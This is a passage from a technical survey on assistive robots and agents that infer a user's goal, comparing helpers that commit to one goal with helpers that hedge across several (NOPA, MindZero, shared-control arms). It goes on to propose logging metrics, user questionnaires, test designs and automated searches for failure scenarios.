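Companion characters in cooperative computer games face the same problem, since they have to guess what the player is trying to do. In *CAPIR*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) split a game into subtasks and model each as a Markov decision process. Their helper infers which subtask the player is working on and assists with it. They report that it helps a person play nearly as well as a human helper does. That result compares the helper with people, not with a helper that committed to the most likely subtask, so it does not show whether committing would have worked better or worse.

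*POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2012) describes a companion that plans over its belief about the player's intentions and calculates how its own actions will change that belief. It can therefore value a move for the information it provides. Because this companion both hedges and probes, any advantage over a committing companion could come from either.

### Fetching and carrying in a simulated home

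In games with only a few subtasks, the assistant has little to guess about the user's goal. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a harder test called Online Watch-And-Help, in which a helper in a simulated apartment watches someone do a household task and joins in. The task might be to set a table, load a dishwasher, stock a fridge, prepare a meal or fetch snacks. There are 661 possible goals, which differ in the objects needed, how many of each, and where they go.

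NOPA keeps 20 goal hypotheses at a time. A neural network proposes them by comparing the apartment's original state with its present one. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps. If the person then does something outside that plan, NOPA discards the hypothesis. When none are left, it draws 20 new ones.

The helper looks for a *subgoal*, such as "a plate on the kitchen table" or "a plate in the person's hand", and it scores each one by

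V = p × max(L_M − L_H, 0) − L_H − (penalty for disturbing the home)

Here p is the share of hypotheses that include the subgoal, L_M is the number of steps the person would need to reach it, and L_H is the number the helper would need. The penalty encourages the helper to put back objects that turn out to be unnecessary.

Suppose the person would be holding the next plate in 8 steps and would have it on a table in 15. The helper could hand the plate over in 3 steps or put it on either of two tables in 5, and the hypotheses are split evenly between the tables. Leaving out the penalty, handing it over scores 5 − 3 = 2, and putting it on a table scores 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0. The helper therefore brings the plate to the person. Once more than 70% of the hypotheses are for the same table, it puts the plate there. The switch from a hedge to a commitment comes from the scores, so the designer doesn't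 have to set a threshold.

The formula has no term for the effort the person spends undoing a mistake. Patel and Chernova's household simulation shows that this effort can be large. They separate robot actions that the user reverses from those that force the user to change a planned action, for instance by looking for a bowl that the robot put on the wrong shelf. They call the second kind *perturbed* actions.

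| Robot | Net actions saved | Actions perturbed | Extra effort per perturbed action at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO, which predicts the next action from habits | 2.1% | 18.1% | 0.1 actions |
| GAP, which infers goals | 17.7% | 11.7% | 1.5 actions |
| Ideal helper that knows the future | 44.4% | 8.2% | 5.4 actions |

The last column divides the first figure by the second. Even the helper that knew what the user would do next perturbed 8.2% of the user's actions.

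### How far NOPA tests hedging

Puig and colleagues compared NOPA with other helpers, including one that takes the single most probable goal from NOPA's neural network, plans toward it, and picks again at every step. The gift-wrapping study had no helper like this, which commits to one goal but keeps watching the person. The helpers were tested in 100 episodes in two apartments not used in training, with a planner playing the person. NOPA sped up the task more than any other helper except one that knew the true goal. Its advantage over the committing helper was larger when the network had learned from 300 examples instead of 6,000, which fits the idea that hedging matters most when predictions are poor.

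Puig and colleagues credit the advantage to the use of several goals. But NOPA also checks its hypotheses against the person's behavior, which the committing helper does not, and NOPA became significantly slower without this check. Part of the gap therefore comes from better inference. Another helper used NOPA's own hypotheses, made a plan for each, and took whichever first action appeared most often, but it also did worse than NOPA. A helper that keeps several goals therefore also has to look for intermediate steps that the goals share.

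In one episode, the person took a fork at step 8. NOPA inferred that they were setting a table for at least one and went to get a plate at step 9. The destination became clear only at step 10, when the person walked toward the kitchen table.

Ten people then replaced the simulated person in 40 trials, or ten for each of four conditions: alone, with NOPA, with the committing helper, and with a helper that pursued a random goal. The conditions ranked in the same order as with the simulated person, and NOPA's performance did not differ significantly between real and simulated people (p = 0.40). Ten trials per condition are enough to show that NOPA still works with people, but too few to measure its advantage over commitment precisely.

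Puig and colleagues place their work in a line of research that includes *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* by Fern, Natarajan, Judah and Tadepalli (2014). They say this research shows that accurate goal inference improves both the measured and the perceived performance of an assistant. That supports inferring the goal, but it does not establish what an assistant should do while it is still unsure of the goal.

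### Training a model to keep several hypotheses

NOPA depends on a network that learned from thousands of examples with known goals. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to list possible goals and give each a probability, without telling it the true goals. The model receives a reward for goals that explain what the person did:

R = Σ qᵢ log(Pᵢ × πᵢ) − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

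For each hypothesis i, qᵢ is the probability the model assigns, Pᵢ is how likely the person's actions are if the hypothesis is true, and πᵢ is how plausible the goal is before considering those actions. A planner or a larger language model estimates Pᵢ. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is larger when the model spreads them more evenly.

The entropy term keeps the model from committing. Suppose P × π is 0.08 for hypothesis A and 0.02 for hypothesis B. By Bayes' rule, the beliefs should be 80% and 20%.

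| Probabilities for A and B | Reward | Reward without the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | −2.53 | −2.53 |
| 80% and 20% | −2.30 | −2.80 |
| 50% and 50% | −2.53 | −3.22 |

The model scores highest by reporting the correct belief when the entropy term is included. Without that term, it scores highest by assigning all the probability to the more likely hypothesis, even when the other has a 20% chance of being true.

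Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models in two settings. In the first, a person on a 10 × 10 grid wants to put two of eight objects next to each other, giving 28 possible pairs. The model keeps two hypotheses, and the helper weights each move's value by the hypotheses' probabilities. The helper tries to fetch the object the person will need second, and it follows extra rules for giving way and not blocking the person's path. The second setting is Online Watch-And-Help, where the model lists ten hypotheses and NOPA's planner chooses the subgoal.

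They measure help by the *speedup*, which is the person's time when the helper stands still divided by their time with its help, minus one. If a task takes 60 steps alone and 50 with help, the speedup is 20%, and the person saves a sixth of the time.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a helper that acts too early on a wrong goal can incur a large penalty when it later changes its mind. The speedup measure does not penalize this separately. Steps spent walking to the wrong object and back bring no benefit, and the speedup falls below zero only if the helper obstructs the person or moves something they need. On average, a wrong guess was therefore much less harmful than on the shared arm. A helper that pursued random goals had a speedup of 0% on the grid and −2.2% in the household.

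| Source of the goal hypotheses | Speedup on the grid | Speedup in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0% | −2.2% |
| Best small model before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Best MindZero model | 24.5% | 19.1% |

On the grid, the two large commercial models, which had no special training for the task, changed their predictions so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up before the task ended. An assistant can thus fail by switching between goals as well as by sticking to a wrong one. In the household, Gemini-3-Flash came within 1.4 points of the best MindZero model, a small gap for a test of 16 episodes.

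To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained reduced versions of the best household model.

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19.1% |
| Without the plausibility estimate π | 17.0% |
| With one hypothesis instead of several | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy term | 5.2% |

The version with one hypothesis is the closest in this work to a committing assistant. It used the same planner, which treats a single hypothesis as certain, and it could change its guess at every step. It cut the person's time by about 9%, compared with 16% for the complete version. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller saving to premature commitment early in the task, when the person's actions have revealed little about the goal. Its computation took about a third less time. The comparison is cleaner than NOPA's but imperfect, because the versions were trained separately and the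 one-hypothesis version may also predict goals less accurately.

The version without the entropy term did worse than the one with a single hypothesis, so keeping a list of goals may not help if the model's probabilities are overconfident. But with 16 episodes and no margins of error, the order of the two weakest versions could be due to chance.

### MindZero with real users

Twelve university students each did household tasks from the test set in the simulated apartment. They worked alone or with a helper whose hypotheses came from the untrained small model, its MindZero version, or Gemini-3-Flash. The table gives the average number of steps for each of four tasks.

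| Task | Alone | Untrained model | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Second | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| Third | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| Fourth | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not significant (p = 0.24). Each average has a standard error of about 6 points across only four tasks, so neither is precise. All the helpers used the same planner and differed only in the model that supplied the hypotheses. No participant worked with a helper that considered only one goal, so the direct evidence that considering several works better than considering one comes from simulated people.

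In the second task, participants needed 11 more steps with the untrained model's help than without help. Users can therefore lose a fifth of their time to an assistant's mistakes even when they can keep working while it makes them. The simulation's average for random goals does not show cases like this.

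## Measuring wrong commitments, recovery costs and user ratings

A designer can test a committing or a hedging assistant with the same kind of log. At every moment, the log should record the time, the arm's position, the user's input, the assistant's belief and the movement the assistant added. The added movement is the actual movement minus the movement the user's input alone would have produced, which for a blending arm equals α(P − U).

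The log must also include the user's true goal, which the experimenter should assign or ask for before the trial. Asking afterwards is unreliable because some participants in the eye-tracking study changed their goal to suit the robot.

### What to compute from the log

Suppose a user wants a potato 20 cm from the fork and steers toward it at 2 cm per second. This invented log lists separately how much the user and the assistant each move the fork. A negative number means movement away from the potato.

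| Seconds | Distance at start (cm) | Moved by user (cm) | Moved by assistant (cm) | Distance at end (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 3–4 | 16 | 4 | −8 | 20 |
| 5–6 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 7–10 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The trial took 10 seconds, the same time the user would have needed alone, so a tester who compared only total times would conclude that the assistant had done nothing.

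The share of trials with a wrong commitment includes each trial in which, for at least half a second, the assistant's help matched what it would have done if it were certain of a wrong goal and differed from what it would have done if it were certain of the true one. The tester checks this by replaying the log through the assistant's software with the belief in each goal set to 100% in turn. This also works for hedging assistants, which never explicitly choose a goal but act almost as if they had once they believe one is much more likely than the others. The measure ignores help that suits every goal, such as turning the fork. In the example, the wrong commitment lasts from second 3 to second 4.

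The *time until the first useful help* is how long the assistant's own movement takes to start bringing the arm closer to the true goal, which is 6 seconds here. If two goals are close together, help toward the wrong one can count as useful at first.

To measure recovery cost, the tester estimates how long the trial would have taken without the wrong help. If the user had steered alone from second 3 to second 6, they would have been 8 cm from the potato instead of 16 and would have finished after 8 seconds, so the wrong commitment lost 2 seconds. Correct help from second 3 would have finished the task after 6 seconds, so the loss compared with correct help was 4 seconds. The break-even rule measures gains and losses against giving no help, so L is 2 seconds here. The estimate depends on the user's unassisted speed, so every participant should also do some trials alone. Spills, knocked-over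 objects and failed grasps should be counted separately, because discarding failed trials removes the most serious errors.

*User effort* includes the total joystick input, the number of mode switches and the time the user spends pushing against the assistant. In the example, the user pushed against it for 2 of the 10 seconds.

Unplanned wrong commitments tend to occur when the user steers badly or the objects are crowded. Those trials would be slow anyway, so comparing them with the other trials exaggerates the recovery cost. Dragan and Srinivasa avoided this by staging errors in randomly chosen trials, but staged errors don't show how often the predictor fails. The test therefore needs staged trials to estimate L and ordinary trials to estimate p.

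The assistant's belief about the user's goal is a poor substitute for these measures. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) simulated a person labeling three boxes while a hedging robot stamped them, and recorded the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong box at any time.

| Simulated scenario | Highest probability of a wrong box | Task time |
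|---|---|---|
| Boxes far apart | 0.4 | 38 s |
| Boxes close together | 0.8 | 31 s |
| Wrong box near the person's path | 0.9 | 77 s |

In the fastest of these tasks, the robot at one point held a very wrong belief about the person's goal. The boxes were close together, so the robot could move toward all of them and switch quickly when the person started on one. In the third scenario, the robot slowed down to allow for the wrong box, but Bhatt and colleagues found that this hardly affected the total time. In a fourth, the robot never gave a wrong box a probability above 0.3, but it was slow because its arm came close to its joint limits and had to replan.

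For a robot that works beside the user, the log should also include waiting time, collisions and premature starts. *HABIT* (2026), a training dataset for robots that work with people, counts these mistakes separately from slips of the gripper. When the person's and the robot's steps depended on each other, the robot's most common mistake was starting its next step before the person had finished theirs. *HRIBench* (2026) also reports robots acting before a person has finished signaling what to do. Its tests show that a robot can complete the task and still break timing or safety requirements, so a success rate alone is not enough.

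### Asking users about control, liking and preference

A questionnaire should ask separately whether users felt in control, whether they would like to use the assistant, and which of two assistants they prefer, because the answers can differ. In both studies of the shared arm, people felt less in control with hedging, yet Javdani and colleagues report that they preferred hedging in the feeding task.

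Asking users about helpfulness can't replace asking them about control. In the 2012 study, ratings of the robot's helpfulness and of its quality as a teammate correlated with preference above 0.85, so they added little information beyond preference. But some participants who chose a mode because they liked being in control still said the aggressive mode was more helpful.

The tester should ask users which assistant they prefer after each kind of task, because an average over easy and hard tasks can hide opposite preferences. The order in which users try the assistants also matters, since people improve with practice. Dragan and Srinivasa balanced the order of the modes and tasks across participants and included the number of completed tasks in their analysis.

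### How accurate a committing assistant has to be

The measures can be combined to compare the two designs. In this invented example, a right commitment saves 6 seconds, a wrong one costs 20, and hedging saves 3 seconds every time. If the committing assistant picks the right goal 80% of the time, it saves

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8 seconds on average

| Share of commitments that are right | Average time saved by committing | Average time saved by hedging |
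|---|---|---|
| 70% | −1.8 s | 3 s |
| 80% | 0.8 s | 3 s |
| 90% | 3.4 s | 3 s |
| 95% | 4.7 s | 3 s |

Committing beats no help when prediction accuracy is above about 77%, but it matches hedging only at about 88%. A designer who compares committing only with unassisted steering would approve it at 80% accuracy, although hedging saves almost four times as much time. If a better way of releasing the arm halved the time lost to a wrong commitment to 10 seconds, committing would match hedging at about 81%.

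A short test can't settle such a close comparison. If 88 of 100 commitments are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 82% to 94%, and the average saving from 1.3 to 4.4 seconds. Estimating the accuracy to within 2 points takes about 1,000 commitments.

### What the published comparisons can show

The assistants compared in the arm studies differed in how much they helped as well as in how they chose the direction of that help. In the feeding study, hedging may have done better because it gave more help, gave it earlier, or aimed it better. Participants said the early help with turning the fork and getting close to the food was most useful, which suggests that timing mattered a lot.

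Blending can also be slower when there is no uncertainty about the goal. Fontaine and Nikolaidis simulated blending and hindsight optimization with one goal and one obstacle. In the scenarios without a collision, blending took 7.95 seconds on average and hindsight optimization took 6.70. The simulated user's commands sometimes opposed the robot's and were often weaker, so the average of the two commands was slow. The scenarios came from a search for slow ones, so these averages don't describe ordinary use. But they show that hedging isn't necessarily the cause of a time difference between the two methods.

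The committing assistants also used different rules. The grasping study based confidence on distance, the blending arm in the obstacle simulation had a fixed share of control, and Bhatt and colleagues tested one that takes over completely when the probability of a goal passes a threshold. All three count as blending, but each would make different errors. If a hedging assistant beats one of them at one threshold, that doesn't show that hedging would beat the best committing assistant.

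Small samples are the main limitation of the ratings. When ten participants each try both assistants, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference in ratings only if that difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the individual differences. Detecting a difference half that size with the same probability takes about 34 participants, more than any of the arm studies described here had. A result of "no significant preference" from ten people therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent.

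The participants were mostly able-bodied, and many were students or had experience with robots. Many people who need a robot arm can control only a few directions of movement at a time. To undo a wrong movement, they may have to switch modes as well as push the control, so recovery could take more effort and early help could be more valuable. Kim and colleagues found that users with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for grasping, but their study compared manual with autonomous control, not commitment with hedging.

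Participants also used each assistant only briefly and had one assigned goal per trial. Javdani and colleagues note that Nikolaidis and colleagues modeled users who adapt to the assistance and may switch to the robot's goal. If a log omits the user's original goal, a trial with such a switch would look like a correct prediction.

### A test that separates timing from direction

A test can vary when help starts independently of where it is aimed.

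| | Help starts at once | Help starts when the leading belief passes a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed using all the goals | Ordinary hedging | Late hedging |
| Aimed at the leading goal | Early commitment | Ordinary predict-then-act |

The arm studies compared ordinary hedging with a form of predict-then-act, so they can't separate the effect of helping early from the effect of aiming at several goals. If committing early to one goal did as well as ordinary hedging, the advantage of hedging would come from timing. If late hedging beat ordinary predict-then-act, aiming at several goals would be useful in itself.

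The assistants in each column must also help with equal strength. The software can calculate how strongly the hedging assistant helps at each moment and apply the same strength to the committing assistant's help, in a different direction. In the earlier example with three bites, the assistant that commits early would pull at 83% of full strength, as the hedging assistant does, but straight toward the carrot.

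The tester should try several thresholds, for example 60%, 75% and 90%. With two directions of help, this makes eight versions, including the two that start immediately. Ten 20-second trials with each version take a little under half an hour without breaks. The tester should use one group of participants to choose the threshold and another to compare the assistants, because picking the best threshold and reporting its results from the same trials would make commitment look better than it is.

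In a random fifth of the trials, all versions of the assistant could start with the same false belief, such as 80% confidence in the wrong bite, to compare how they recover. In other trials, a voice could name a new bite when the fork is halfway to the first, and the log would record how long the assistant takes to turn its help toward the new goal. Hedging may have little advantage here, because the assistant may already be nearly certain of the old goal.

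The test should run for several weeks and include people who would use the arm in daily life, with their own input devices. Asking participants about their preference after each session would show whether a dislike of hedging fades with practice, as it did for one participant in the grasping study. The test of FolderPredictor showed that long trials are feasible for software too.

### Searching for failures automatically

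Unusual failures rarely show up even in a large user study. If one trial in 500 goes badly wrong, a study needs about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Simulation can cover many more situations. The bottle search by Fontaine and Nikolaidis, for instance, tried 10,000 scenes in about 20 minutes on a 64-core computer.

The search keeps a scene for each combination of distance between goals and user imprecision, because designers need to know how close two goals can be, or how imprecise a user can be, before the assistant fails. The worst scene overall is easy to find but unlikely to happen, such as one where the user steadily pushes the wrong way. An optimizer that looked only for slow scenes filled 39% of the combinations, fewer than random sampling did.

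Random sampling did worst when the researchers sorted the scenes by how rational the user's steering looked, filling only 22% of those combinations. One badly placed point on the path is enough to make a simulated user look irrational, and nearly every random path has one. The random sample therefore included few near-perfect users, although the failure with the two bottles in a line occurred with such a user.

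In the obstacle scene, the arm collided under blending when the user steered very imprecisely, and even when the user was nearly perfect. Hindsight optimization sometimes ran out of time when the goal was directly behind the obstacle, because the arm kept alternating between reaching for the goal and backing away.

Bhatt and colleagues made the search more efficient with neural networks that predict how a scene will turn out. The search looks for bad scenes among the predictions, simulates the most promising ones, and trains the networks on the results. With the same number of simulations, it found failures in scenes with far-apart goals and nearly perfect steering, where the earlier method had found none. When a search finds no failures in an area, it may therefore only have been too weak. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reports that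 no scene ran out of time when the goals were more than a certain distance apart, however imprecise the user was.

In the box-labeling task, the search found a wrong commitment by a hedging robot. The person had finished box 1 and the robot had finished box 3, so the robot still had to stamp boxes 1 and 2. If the person went to box 1 or box 3 next, the robot's best choice was box 2, which was closer. The robot went to box 2 because the person was more likely to choose one of those two boxes than box 2. The person also went to box 2, and the robot had to go back to box 1. This happened partly because the robot still considered box 1 a possible goal for the person, who had already labeled it.

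The researchers recreated four of the scenes with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated person's movements. This shows that the robot really behaves this way, but not that people would move that way. The simulated person walked to the chosen box whatever the robot did, but a real person might switch to another. The search also exposed errors in the simulation, such as places the real arm could reach but the simulated one could not.

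Designers can use the failures to improve the assistant. Nikolaidis reports that his team changed the shared arm's cost function to prevent the failures they had found. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, automate this step for robots that follow written instructions. Their search varies object positions, lighting, colors and camera position, and runs the robot four times in each scene. It gives no credit for scenes where all four runs fail, because the task may be impossible there and the robot has no successful run to learn from. The researchers then train the robot on its own successes in the remaining scenes.

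For one of the three robot models, success on the fifth of the difficult scenes set aside for testing rose from 38% to 82%, while success on the standard tasks fell from 98% to 96%. A designer who tunes an assistant on failure scenes likewise needs to test it on both new difficult scenes and ordinary ones.

Zhao and colleagues' robots work alone, so the search doesn't cover how a person reacts to wrong help. *GenPHRI* (2026) does include people, in 50 automatically generated caregiving scenes, but it uses the scenes as a fixed set of tests and doesn't search for failures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest connecting simulation with real use by placing objects for participants where the simulated arm failed and seeing whether people steer in the ways that cause the failure.
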